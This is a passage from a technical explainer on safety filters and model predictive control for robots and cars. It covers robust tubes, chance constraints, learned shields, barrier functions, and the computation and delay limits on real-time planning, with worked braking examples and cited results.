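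The same happens with safety constraints. Suppose the road has a second lane with little training data, where a learned simulator predicts that the car can brake at 8 m/s² when it can really brake at only 5 m/s². A plan picked at random would rarely depend on this mistake. But the controller is rewarded for speed, and the mistake allows it to plan to hold 20 m/s in that lane until an obstacle is only 25 m away. It therefore changes lanes and hits the obstacle at 12 m/s. Learned simulators are especially prone to this problem because, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) points out, they are typically unreliable outside their training data.

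A safety filter that searches for a plan has the same weakness, though it is milder because the filter doesn't maximise reward. The filter accepts an action as soon as one of many possible plans appears safe, so a single false prediction can let an unsafe action through. Model predictive shielding simulates only one fixed backup manoeuvre, so it has fewer chances to find a plan that wrongly appears safe. However, a policy trained behind the shield may still learn to propose actions that the shield wrongly accepts.

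### Keeping a tube around the plan

*Robust MPC* requires a plan to satisfy the constraints for every possible sequence of disturbances within the horizon, where each disturbance comes from a known, bounded set. In Mayne's formulation, the next state is $f(x,u,w)$, where $w$ is the disturbance.

If the plan were a fixed list of actions, the possible futures would often spread so far apart that no plan could keep them all within the constraints. Designers therefore account for the corrections the controller will make along the way. For linear systems, Mayne describes a common choice in which each planned action has the form $v_k + Kx_k$. The optimiser chooses $v_k$, and the fixed matrix $K$ steers the system back when it drifts. The states the system can still reach form a *tube* around the planned path. The designer tightens the constraints on the path so that the whole tube stays within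 the real limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use this idea in the version of their predictive safety filter that allows for model errors. They scale every limit to 1, so that the constraints read $A_x x \le 1$, and let the planned state at step $i$ use only part of the range:

$$A_x x_i \le 1-\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

This is the same sum as in the error bound above, with $\sqrt\rho$ in place of $L$. Here $\rho$ is below 1, and one step of correction leaves at most about a fraction $\sqrt\rho$ of a deviation. Wabersich and Zeilinger prefer this to a Lipschitz bound, which they warn can become prohibitively large. Their proof only requires that a correcting controller exists, so the designer doesn't have to construct one.

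Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every tightening $\epsilon$ there is some size of model error that the filter can tolerate. If the real error stays below that size and a first plan exists, the system never breaks a constraint. The theorem doesn't give the size, so they suggest finding it by simulation, lowering the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the tightened limits.

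Tightening the limits can remove much of the permitted range. In the pendulum experiment, $\epsilon$ was 0.02 and $\rho$ was 0.99, so each correction removed only about 0.5% of a deviation. By step 20, the end of the horizon, the tightening removes 38% of the permitted range, which lowers the upper angle limit from 185° to about 114°. The pendulum could still reach the upright position because the limits at the current step are not tightened, but the rest of the plan had to lead quickly back down. At step 58, $\epsilon_i$ exceeds 1 and no state is permitted, so a horizon that long would be impossible. With the same $\epsilon$, a system that removes 10% of a deviation per step would never lose more than 20% of its range.

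Sensor errors widen the tube further, because the prediction starts from an inexact estimate of the state. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) combines a safety filter with an *observer*, a program that estimates the state from noisy measurements. The filter also tightens the constraints by a bound on the estimation error, which again has the form of a geometric sum. The proof then covers disturbances and noise up to a known limit.

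### A tube for a learned linear simulator

Someone still has to find out how large the one-step error can be. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, estimate it from data. Their method, RAMPS, learns a linear simulator that predicts the next state as $Az + Bu + c$. They then take the largest error $\varepsilon$ on data that they had held back from training. If a limit has the form $p^\top z + b \le 0$, the shield tightens it at step $j$ by

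$$E_j = \sum_{l=0}^{j-1} \varepsilon\,\|p^\top A^l\|_1.$$

Each term covers one past error, and the matrix power $A^l$ describes how much that error has grown after $l$ further steps. The shield also restricts how quickly the system may approach a limit, then picks the permitted action closest to the action the policy proposed. As training produces new data, the method refits the simulator and the error bound.

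Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS with two simulators on three simulated robots. One simulator was an ordinary linear regression. The other was a *Koopman* model, in which a neural network first converts the state into features whose behaviour is closer to linear. They compared RAMPS with three learning methods that have no shield and with SPICE, an earlier shield that they had also given a Koopman model. The table shows the average number of safety violations over the whole of training:

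| Robot | RAMPS, linear regression | RAMPS, Koopman | Best method without a shield | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 193 | 172 | 620 | 459 |
| Cheetah | 7 | 26 | 122 | 169 |
| Ant | 162 | 111 | 1,221 | Failed |

RAMPS reduced violations by roughly 70% to 95% compared with the best method without a shield. Linear regression did about as well as the more complicated Koopman model, so most of the benefit seems to come from the shield. The remaining violations would not have happened with a true error bound and a plan at every step. The largest error in past data is only an estimate of the largest error a robot will encounter, and a robot that is still learning keeps reaching new states.

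### Accepting a small probability of failure

Some disturbances have no known upper limit, so no tube can be certain to contain them. *Stochastic MPC* replaces the hard limit with a *chance constraint*, which a plan meets if the probability of staying within the limit is high enough:

$$P(x_k \in X) \ge 1-\delta$$

Mayne also describes a weaker alternative that applies the limit only to the average outcome. A car would satisfy that condition if it stopped one metre short of the obstacle half the time and overran it by one metre the other half.

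Suppose the car's braking differs from road to road and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5. The required probability of stopping in time then determines where the car has to start braking:

| Probability of stopping in time | Braking the plan relies on | Distance at which braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 m/s² | 40 m |
| 99% | 3.84 m/s² | 52 m |
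| 99.9% | 3.45 m/s² | 58 m |
| 99.9999% | 2.62 m/s² | 76 m |

The last rows depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. If one road in a thousand is icy, the true probability of failure can be far above one in a million, even if the normal distribution fits all the other roads perfectly.

It also matters whether the probability applies to a single step or to the whole run. A controller that meets a limit with 99% probability at each step, ten times a second, would get through a minute without a violation only 0.2% of the time if the steps were independent. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore require all constraints to hold at all times together with probability $p_S$:

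$$\Pr\big(x(k)\in X,\; u(k)\in U \;\text{ for all } k\big) \ge p_S$$

They do this by choosing an error bound that the simulator's error stays within at every step with probability $p_S$. If the bound holds, the tube guarantees that the real system satisfies the constraints. A higher $p_S$ requires either a larger error bound, and so tighter constraints, or a more accurate simulator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the permitted risk among the steps instead. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with every prediction, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the training data. The paper's shield makes the same check as model predictive shielding, but it predicts an ellipsoid of likely states at each step instead of a single state. Every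 ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last one must also lie inside a known safe set. Reducing the permitted risk $\epsilon_t$ for a step makes its ellipsoid larger.

The probability of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the per-step risks $\epsilon_t$. On a simulated hopping robot, the allowed risk was 1 in 10,000 per step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, these risks add up to 10%, so the method guarantees only a 90% chance of avoiding failure. Calculating the ellipsoids by formula still takes much less computation than random sampling. By a sampling rule that Goodall and Belardinelli cite, confirming a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 rollouts before every action.

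The guarantee depends on a backup controller and safe set supplied by the designer, large enough standard deviations, and errors that roughly follow a normal distribution. In tests on ten simulated tasks with five training runs each, the shielded agents had violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to give reliable standard deviations, but none at the end.

The shield's caution reduced performance in some tasks. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned an average reward of 31. An unshielded method called constrained policy optimisation earned 152, with a 98% probability of staying safe. The hopping robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for not falling, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the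 size of the safe set, so a better simulator alone might not have helped.

### Treating disagreement as danger

A tube is useful only where the designer knows how large the error can be. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore also restrict where the filter may plan. For every planned state and action, the simulator estimates a set of possible errors, all of which must be small enough for the tube to absorb. The filter thus avoids states with too little data, but can plan through them later as data accumulate.

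Neural networks don't provide such a set by themselves. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately to predict the same thing. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. In Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, a prediction counts as certain if

$$\mathbb{H}(\hat x_{k+1}) \le \lambda,$$

where $\mathbb{H}$ measures the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, as indicated by disagreement in the ensemble, and the designer chooses $\lambda$. Dyna-SAuR treats leaving the certain region as a failure, exactly like falling over.

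The method repeats three stages. It first trains the ensemble on all data collected so far. Then it trains a safety filter entirely inside the ensemble, with a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain and a large penalty for leaving that region. Finally, it trains the task policy with the filter restricting its actions and runs the policy in the real environment, which produces more data. The new data enlarges the certain region, so the next filter can permit more actions. The trained filter is a neural network that rules out some actions in each state without running rollouts.

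Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near its physical limits, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. They averaged the results over ten training runs. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, and at most one failure per run on the cart. It received more reward than the two other safe learning methods on the cart and matched the better of them on the walker. A method with a similar simulator but no safety mechanism received more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

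Dyna-SAuR started with a data set, while the two other safe methods first practised for the same number of steps. The comparison does not count failures during this initial phase. Caution also limited the walker's progress. Its reward was good but stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method has trouble expanding the certain region when there are many state variables.

Dyna-SAuR offers no safety guarantee for the real system. Its filter is only as safe as the ensemble is accurate inside the region it counts as certain. Some errors also cause little disagreement between the networks. If all the car's data dates from when its brakes were new, every network will predict braking at 5 m/s², even though the worn brakes can no longer achieve it. An ensemble can therefore help when the car first encounters an icy road, but it wouldn't have helped the car with worn brakes.

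### Finding a way back when no plan exists

With any of these methods, a disturbance can still be larger than the designer allowed for. The planning problem may then have no solution, so the filter returns no action just when one matters most. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) softens the constraints so that the system returns to the safe set.

Simply permitting violations at a penalty makes the problem solvable, but doesn't ensure that the system recovers. After one step, the controller could follow the rest of its old plan with the same total violation, so nothing forces the total down. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. Let $c(x) \le 0$ describe the safe states, and let the *slack* $\xi_i \ge 0$ be the violation permitted at step $i$. Before choosing an action, the filter calculates the smallest possible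 total:

$$h(x) = \min \; \alpha\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\|$$

subject to

$$c(x_i) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \qquad h_f(x_N) \le \xi_N$$

The limits on the actions stay hard. The tightening $\Delta_i$ starts at zero and grows with every step. Suppose it grows by 0.004 per step and the plan needs a slack of 0.100 at step 3. One step later, the same predicted state is at step 2, where the limit is looser by 0.004, so the slack needed is only 0.096. The total slack therefore falls as the system follows the plan.

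The function $h_f$ does the same job at the end of the plan. It is a control barrier function for a terminal safe set, but with the sign reversed, so safe states have values of zero or less. Outside the set, some permitted action always lowers $h_f$.

After computing the smallest possible slacks, the filter solves a second problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't increase them. If the weight $\alpha$ is large enough, $h$ is a control barrier function. The system then converges to the states that need no slack, provided it starts within a certain region and there are no further disturbances. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

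Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a car that had a target speed of 5 m/s and had to stay within 2 m of the centre line. They started it outside its limits, at the extreme points of the region covered by the theorem, and gave the filter a horizon of 2.5 seconds. The car returned to the safe set in every run they show. The method requires solving a second optimisation problem at each step, and the tightening makes the safe set slightly smaller. The first problem depends only on the current state, so the computer can solve it while the policy is still calculating its proposal.

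The method suits limits that a system can cross and return from, such as a lane marking or a maximum temperature. It couldn't save the car with weak brakes, because the car can't undo a collision.

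## How much computation does each action need, and how does that limit speed?

A machine keeps moving while its computer predicts. A controller that acts ten times a second therefore has a tenth of a second for each decision. Within this *sampling period*, $\Delta t$, it has to measure the state, simulate possible futures and choose an action:

$$t_{\text{measure}}+t_{\text{predict}}+t_{\text{choose}}\le\Delta t$$

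A small policy network easily finishes within the control period because the computer evaluates it only once per action. A predictive controller simulates many steps, often for many plans, so prediction usually takes up most of the period.

Suppose the car's computer needs 10 microseconds for one simulator step. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and simulates 1,000 rollouts for each action. Each rollout has 40 steps, which cover the 4 seconds the car takes to stop. One processor running the rollouts in sequence would need 1,000 × 40 × 10 µs = 0.4 s, four times the sampling period. Even if measuring the car's state and choosing an action took no time, the processor could finish only 250 rollouts before the next action was due.

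With 1,000 processors, each simulates one rollout of 40 steps at 10 µs per step, so all finish in 0.4 ms. More processors don't shorten this, because each step starts from the state that the previous step produced.

Acting more often requires more computation and leaves less time for it. If the car acts every 0.05 seconds, a 4-second rollout has 80 steps, so the same 1,000 rollouts take 0.8 seconds in sequence. The car also has half as much time to compute them, so it needs at least 16 processors instead of four.

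### Trying every plan

The most thorough planner would simulate every possible sequence of actions. If the car can choose among five levels of acceleration and braking, there are $5^{10}$, or 9.8 million, sequences of 10 steps and $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 steps. At 10 microseconds per simulated step, one processor would need 16 minutes for the 10-step sequences and about 600 years for the 20-step sequences.

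Adding an actuator can increase computation as much as doubling the horizon. If the car can also choose among five steering positions, it has 25 combinations at each step and 95 trillion possible sequences over 10 steps.

If an exhaustive search finds no safe plan, the designer knows that none can be built from the listed actions. The faster methods below usually cannot establish this for a nonlinear machine.

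### Sampling some of the plans

*Random shooting* draws action sequences at random, simulates them, discards those that enter the failure set and executes the first action of the best remaining one. It is simple and runs well in parallel, but it can miss a rare safe plan. Suppose the only way to avoid a collision is to apply the hardest of the five braking levels at all ten steps. That is one of 9.8 million possible sequences, so 1,000 random samples would include it about 0.01% of the time. The designer should always add full braking to the candidates.

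The *cross-entropy method* searches in rounds. It might draw 200 sequences from a normal distribution, keep the best 20, and set the distribution's mean and spread to match them. The next round draws from this narrower distribution. Five rounds of 200 rollouts take as much total computation as one round of 1,000. But each round can't start until the previous one finishes, so the shortest possible computation time for the car rises from 0.4 to 2 ms.

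Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses a weighted average of all the samples. *Sampling at Scale* (2026) describes the calculation. The controller starts from a current plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and adds random noise $\epsilon_t^{(k)}$ to every action to produce sample $k$. It simulates all $K$ samples, adds up the cost $J^{(k)}$ of each one, and converts the costs to weights:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(-J^{(k)}/\lambda)}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}\exp(-J^{(r)}/\lambda)}$$

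It then shifts each action by the weighted average of the noise:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ determines how strongly MPPI prefers cheap rollouts. For three rollouts with costs of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are:

| $\lambda$ | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

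MPPI discards nearly everything except the best sample when $\lambda$ is very small, and barely distinguishes good plans from bad ones when it is very large. After executing the first action, the controller shifts the rest of the plan forward one step and starts the next round from it. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes versions that repeat the sampling several times before acting, and each repetition adds the time of another full rollout.

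Averaging can turn safe plans into an unsafe one. Suppose the obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road. Half the good rollouts steer left around it and half steer right, and both halves score equally well. Their average goes straight into the obstacle. Giving collisions an infinite penalty does not help, because none of the rollouts being averaged collides. The controller has to simulate the averaged plan before executing it, which takes the car another 0.4 ms.

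Graphics processors (GPUs) made MPPI practical for fast vehicles because they perform thousands of calculations at once. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) ran its whole sampling loop in parallel on a GPU. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports that 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds, repeated 40 times a second, require about 4.8 million simulator steps per second. If each step took 10 microseconds, a single processor running them one at a time would need 48 seconds to plan one second of driving.

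### Calculating the best plan

An optimiser uses the simulator's equations to calculate how to improve a plan, so it doesn't need thousands of rollouts. The easiest case is a linear simulator, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, with linear constraints and a convex quadratic cost. Planning is then a *quadratic program* (QP), and a solver can find the best plan without getting stuck at one that is only better than similar plans.

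Many solvers use an *interior-point method*, which adds a penalty that rises steeply near each limit, then improves the plan over a series of iterations. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations for all the planned states and actions together. With $n$ state variables, $m$ action variables and $N$ steps, the system has roughly $N(n+m)$ unknowns. A general linear solver takes work proportional to the cube of that number, $N^3(n+m)^3$.

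Wang and Boyd (2010), in *Fast Model Predictive Control Using Online Optimization*, reduce the work per solver iteration to the order of $N(n+m)^3$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the horizon, $n$ the number of state variables and $m$ the number of control inputs. Each predicted state depends directly only on the previous state and action, so most entries in the equations are zero, and the solver can work through the plan one step at a time. Extending the horizon from 10 to 50 steps then takes 5 times as much work per iteration, compared with 125 times for a general method that ignores this structure.

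The work still grows with the cube of the total number of state variables and actions. The car has two state variables and one action, while a model of the humanoid robot Atlas has 58 state variables and 29 actions. At the same horizon, the formula gives 29³, or about 24,000, times as much work for the robot. Measured times can grow more slowly. In a 2008 version of their work, Wang and Boyd timed a problem with 10 state variables and 3 actions and another with 30 and 8, both with 30 steps. The time per iteration rose from 1.3 to 4.7 ms, a factor of 3.5, while the formula predicts a factor of 25.

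Some solvers first eliminate the states, because the actions determine them. This leaves only $Nm$ unknowns, but every action now affects all later states, so the equations lose their simple structure. In *DAOCP*, Zaupa, Erickson and Johansson (2026) compare the number of arithmetic operations in the main matrix calculation. For a robot with two state variables per motor, keeping the states and working step by step takes fewer operations once the horizon reaches about 11 steps. In their tests on a model of a trotting four-legged robot, increasing the horizon from 10 to 20 steps made the solvers that kept the structure take about twice as long, and the others more than four times as long.

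Safety requirements can lengthen the horizon, which increases the computation each action needs. Grieder, Lüthi and colleagues point out in *Stability & Feasibility of Constrained Receding Horizon Control* that the usual conditions for stability tend to produce small terminal sets. A system that starts far from such a set needs many steps to reach it. The car that had to end every plan at a standstill likewise needed a 4-second horizon to drive at 20 m/s.

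### Repeating the calculation for nonlinear machines

Most robots have nonlinear equations, so their planning problem isn't a QP. A common method, *sequential quadratic programming*, replaces it with a series of QPs:

1. Start from a trial plan, usually the unused part of the previous one.
2. Approximate the simulator and the constraints by linear functions near this plan, and the cost by a quadratic one.
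3. Solve the resulting QP to find a change to the plan.
4. Apply all or part of the change, and repeat from the second step until the plan hardly changes.

Ten repetitions take about ten times as long as one QP, plus the time for the approximations. Many fast controllers therefore perform only one repetition before each action, which is called *real-time iteration*. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) explains that this reduces accuracy, but the next round corrects the approximation around the machine's new state. The scheme can be unsafe because a plan may satisfy the approximated constraints and still violate the real ones.

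Fang and Chou timed one such controller on a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables, using a desktop GPU. They compared it with a conventional solver on a 12-core processor:

| Horizon | GPU | Conventional processor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 10 ms | 127 ms |
| 50 steps | 13 ms | 202 ms |
| 100 steps | 21 ms | 392 ms |
| 200 steps | 36 ms | 760 ms |

An eightfold increase in the horizon made the conventional solver about six times slower and the GPU solver 3.6 times slower. A rollout has to be computed one step at a time, but the GPU can combine linear steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. In theory, its computing time then grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, which would make it about 1.6 times slower here, well below the measured 3.6.

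The GPU version can also calculate a tube around the plan to allow for disturbances. On a simulated drone, this took about 3% of the computing time. The ordinary controller hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs, while the controller with the tube hit none. The tube does not formally include the error from linearising the simulator, but Fang and Chou say that a designer could add it and that this would make the controller more cautious.

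### What happens when an action comes late

Suppose the car's computer needs 0.5 seconds to plan, and the car holds its speed in the meantime. The controller measures a distance of 40 m and correctly calculates that the car must brake fully at once. By the time the command reaches the brakes, the car has travelled another 10 m. It starts to brake 30 m from the obstacle and hits it at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\cdot5\cdot30}=10\text{ m/s}.$$

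For a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the impact speed is $\sqrt{200\tau}$:

| Delay | Distance travelled before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2 cm | 0.4 m/s |
| 20 ms | 40 cm | 2 m/s |
| 100 ms | 2 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 500 ms | 10 m | 10 m/s |

A computer 25 times faster reduces the delay from 500 to 20 ms but lowers the impact speed only from 10 to 2 m/s. A plan that ignores even a small delay can therefore cause a collision.

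*Delay compensation* removes this error by planning from the state in which the action will take effect. The actions the car will carry out during the computation are already set, so the controller simulates them to predict that state. When the car is 50 m from the obstacle and holding 20 m/s, the controller predicts that it will be 40 m away when the next command arrives. It plans full braking from there, and the car stops in time.

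This works only if the delay is known in advance. A designer can make the delay constant by always applying the new action at the end of the sampling period. Predicting across the delay also needs an accurate simulator.

Another method is to read the finished plan at the point that matches the time elapsed since the measurement. *Locomotion on Constrained Footholds via Layered Architectures and Model Predictive Control* (2025) used this with a four-legged Unitree Go2. The computer planned 100 times a second and sent commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, finding the matching point in the plan for each command. This works well if successive plans agree closely. It would not save the car in the 0.5-second example, because the new plan has the car braking from 40 m, but at that point the car was still following the old plan and holding its speed.

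None of these corrections helps the controller respond sooner to something new. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that the surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a target can be out of date before the robot moves. A robot can carry out one plan while computing the next, but its designer must then decide when a new observation should interrupt the old plan.

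Delay therefore limits how fast a machine may safely move. Suppose a stationary obstacle may appear 40 m ahead of the car at any moment. At speed $v$, the car travels $v\tau$ metres before it responds and $v^2/10$ metres while braking, so it must satisfy

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{10}\le40.$$

| Time to respond | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 19.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 17.7 m/s |
| 1 s | 15.6 m/s |

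The response time includes the wait for the next measurement. If a controller measures every 0.1 seconds and computes for 0.1 seconds, it takes 0.2 seconds to respond to an obstacle that appears just after a measurement.

In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) derived safety conditions that account for such limits of digital controllers. He then varied the control loop's frequency on a real two-wheeled vehicle to show when the vehicle stayed safe.

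### Average and worst-case times

A solver that is fast on average may still miss a deadline, because some problems take far more iterations than others. Wang and Boyd point out that a controller with a fixed period has to allow for the worst-case solve time, which is the maximum number of iterations multiplied by the time per iteration.

Zaupa and colleagues timed four solvers on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 7 processor. The task was to stabilise the 58-state Atlas model with a horizon of 30 steps:

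| Solver | Average | Slowest step | Slowest divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| qpOASES | 3.64 ms | 176.59 ms | 49 |
| HPIPM | 1.75 ms | 4.99 ms | 3 |
| DAQP | 0.27 ms | 3.82 ms | 14 |
| DAOCP, their own | 0.03 ms | 1.08 ms | 36 |

With a sampling period of 5 ms, all four seem fast enough on average. At its slowest step, however, qpOASES would finish about 34 periods late, and a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 3.5 m before the solver finished. The true worst-case times may be even longer, because Zaupa and colleagues averaged the time for each simulation step over 50 runs before picking the slowest step.

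HPIPM is an interior-point solver, which typically needs a similar number of iterations each time. The other three are *active-set* solvers. They start by guessing which constraints the best plan will touch, then add or remove constraints from that set until the plan is correct. They are very quick if the same constraints apply as in the previous period, but slow if many change at once. In theory, their worst-case solve time can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

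Such changes are likely in an emergency, when the machine suddenly reaches several of its limits. In the same benchmark, DAOCP took an average of 0.08 ms when a simulated drone followed a demanding path that it could fly, and 0.28 ms when the path was beyond its abilities. The slowest step with qpOASES rose from 0.14 to 1.06 ms. A designer who times a solver only in normal operation can therefore underestimate how long it takes in an emergency.

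A simulation can also hide the delay from computation if it pauses while the solver runs. *Right Model, Right Time* (2026), which tested MPC on a simulated two-legged robot, notes that longer solve times lower the control frequency on a real machine.

### When the deadline passes

A late solver, like a planning problem without a solution, leaves the machine without a new action. Repeating the last action may be acceptable for a slow process, but not for a car approaching an obstacle. A controller with a safe terminal set has a better option:

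1. Start a timer that works independently of the solver.
2. If no new plan has passed every check before the deadline, execute the next action of the last plan that did.
3. If that plan runs out, switch to the backup policy.
4. If a measurement shows that the old plan no longer applies, for example because a new obstacle blocks the path, switch to the backup policy immediately.

The stored plan ends in the terminal set, so the car can still brake in time when that plan runs out, even if the solver never returns another. This requires an accurate simulator and surroundings that match the prediction.

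If the solver hasn't finished by the deadline, the controller could use whatever it has found so far. This is straightforward with random shooting, because every completed rollout is a full simulated future that the controller can check. But an interrupted interior-point solver may return a plan in which the states don't follow from the actions. For example, a car's planned positions might end just short of an obstacle even though the planned braking is too weak to stop it there.

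Wang and Boyd found that such unfinished plans can still control a system well. They simulated six masses connected by springs and stopped the solver after a fixed number of iterations. With only one iteration, 5% of the plans obeyed the system's equations, and control was noticeably worse than with exact MPC. With a higher limit, 68% of the plans obeyed them, and the average value of the control objective was already almost the same as with exact MPC. This is good evidence about performance, but rare collisions may have little effect on an average. A controller that uses an unfinished plan for safety should first simulate the plan's actions from the measured state. For the car, simulating 40 steps takes 0.4 ms.

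### How fast controllers run now

*Code Generation for Receding Horizon Control* (Mattingley, Wang and Boyd, 2010) reported that many control engineers still believed MPC suited only systems that act less than once a second. Computing time is now a minor concern for the typical plant described earlier, which plans once a minute. HPIPM solved the 58-state Atlas problem in at most 5 ms. If solution time grows with the cube of the number of states, a plant with ten times as many states would need about 5 seconds.

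Legged robots have much less time. Fang and Chou ran their controller on a real Unitree Go2, which walked between two obstacles without touching them. The controller planned 50 times a second, and each plan took 16 ms on average, 80% of the 20 ms available. The average doesn't show how often, if ever, the controller missed its deadline. The robot depended on a desktop graphics card and an external motion-capture system.

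Smaller computers can handle similar problems at a somewhat lower rate. *μMPC* (2026) reports solve times of 24 to 38 ms for a 61-state quadruped on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer for robots. Two other solvers took 28 to 84 ms and 173 to 637 ms on the same device. *Dynamic Modeling and MPC for Locomotion of Tendon-Driven Soft Quadruped* (2026) reports a controller that ran at 30 Hz on a Jetson Xavier with a simulated soft robot. At its target speed of 0.08 m/s, the robot moves less than 3 mm between plans, while a car at 20 m/s would move 67 cm in the same time.

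| Machine | Computer | State variables | Horizon | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, real (Fang and Chou) | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 61 | 25 steps, 0.5 s | 16 ms on average, 50 Hz |
| Quadruped (*μMPC*) | Jetson Orin Nano | 61 | 25–100 steps | 24–38 ms |
| Quadruped, simplified model (Zaupa and colleagues) | Laptop, Core Ultra 7 | 13 | 20 steps | 0.24 ms on average, 0.43 ms at worst |
| Small drone, simulated (Zaupa and colleagues) | Laptop, Core Ultra 7 | 13 | 20 steps | 0.08–0.28 ms on average, 0.54 ms at worst |

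Much of the difference between the 61-state and 13-state results comes from how the two models represent the quadruped. The 13-state model represents it as a single rigid body pushed by its feet, while the 61-state model includes every joint. The 13-state model therefore cannot be used to check whether a knee will exceed its range of motion or hit something.

For cars, Fang and Chou timed planning with a simple steering model on a desktop GPU, including calculation of the tube for disturbances. Planning took 9 ms for 10 steps, 15 ms for 50 and 27 ms for 100. A car at 20 m/s travels about half a metre in 27 ms. The 2017 MPPI controller took up to 25 ms for its 100 steps, but it sampled with a more complex vehicle model and did not calculate a tube.

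The drone in the table could fly at up to 15 m/s. At that speed, it would travel less than 1 cm during the slowest DAOCP calculation. A computer light enough for a small drone is usually slower than a laptop. If it were 20 times slower, the same calculation would take 11 ms, and the drone would travel 16 cm in that time.

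## What makes prediction cheaper, and what is given up?

A designer can shorten the time needed to compute each action by doing less computation, spreading it over more processors, or doing most of it before the machine starts. With less computation, the controller may miss the best plan, and sometimes its plan is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Spreading the work takes more hardware. Answers computed in advance are the fastest to use, but they hold only for the machine and limits the designer assumed. Learned terminal sets and feasibility governors also save time by allowing a shorter horizon.

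### Starting from the last plan

MPPI and sequential quadratic programming usually begin their search from the unused part of the previous plan, a technique called a *warm start*. The plan the car makes 50 m from the obstacle already contains the full braking that becomes its only safe choice half a second later. Without the warm start, a thousand random samples would almost certainly miss that braking.

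A learned policy can also guide the search. The MPPI controller in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds action sequences from a policy to its random samples. *Slot-MPC* (2026) trains a network on a small set of expert demonstrations to provide the optimiser's first guess. Such a network may generalise poorly, but its guess only has to be good enough for the optimiser to improve.

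A warm start doesn't change which plans are allowed, so a bad one slows the solver or lowers the reward but doesn't compromise safety, as long as the controller still checks the result. Warm starts have more trouble with sudden changes. If a crate lands on the road, the old plan leads straight into it, and a solver that makes only local improvements may not find a way around. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) warns that such solvers can stop at a plan that breaks a constraint even though a safe plan exists.

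### Settling for a safe plan

A designer who is short of computing time should give up optimality before feasibility. If the car starts to brake 1 m too early, it loses 1 m of progress, but if it starts 1 m too late, it hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s. The proof that a controller with a safe terminal set never runs out of plans also requires only an eligible plan at each step, not the best one.

Finding any eligible plan can take almost as long as finding the best one. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) timed a nonlinear robust MPC controller at an average of 5.2 seconds per step, compared with 4.4 seconds for only checking whether a plan existed. The check did reduce the slowest step from 42 to 6.8 seconds. The long delays occurred when the system was outside the maximal safe set, where the solver kept searching for a plan that didn't exist.

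Real-time iteration performs a single round of sequential quadratic programming per action and can do part of that round in advance. The controller can predict roughly where the machine will be, so it can linearise the simulator before the machine's state is measured. Once the measurement arrives, it only has to solve one quadratic program.

How far the linearised limits are from the real ones depends on the first guess. Suppose a solver has to find the highest speed from which the car can stop within 30 m. The real limit is $v^2/10 \le 30$, so the answer is 17.32 m/s. From a first guess of 20 m/s, the solver replaces the curve with its tangent:

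$$40 + 4(v-20) \le 30$$

This gives 17.5 m/s, from which the car needs 30.6 m to stop. A second round from 17.5 m/s reduces the error to 3 mm. One round per step therefore works well while the situation changes slowly, if the designer leaves a margin for the remaining error. It is least accurate right after a sudden change, when an accurate plan matters most.

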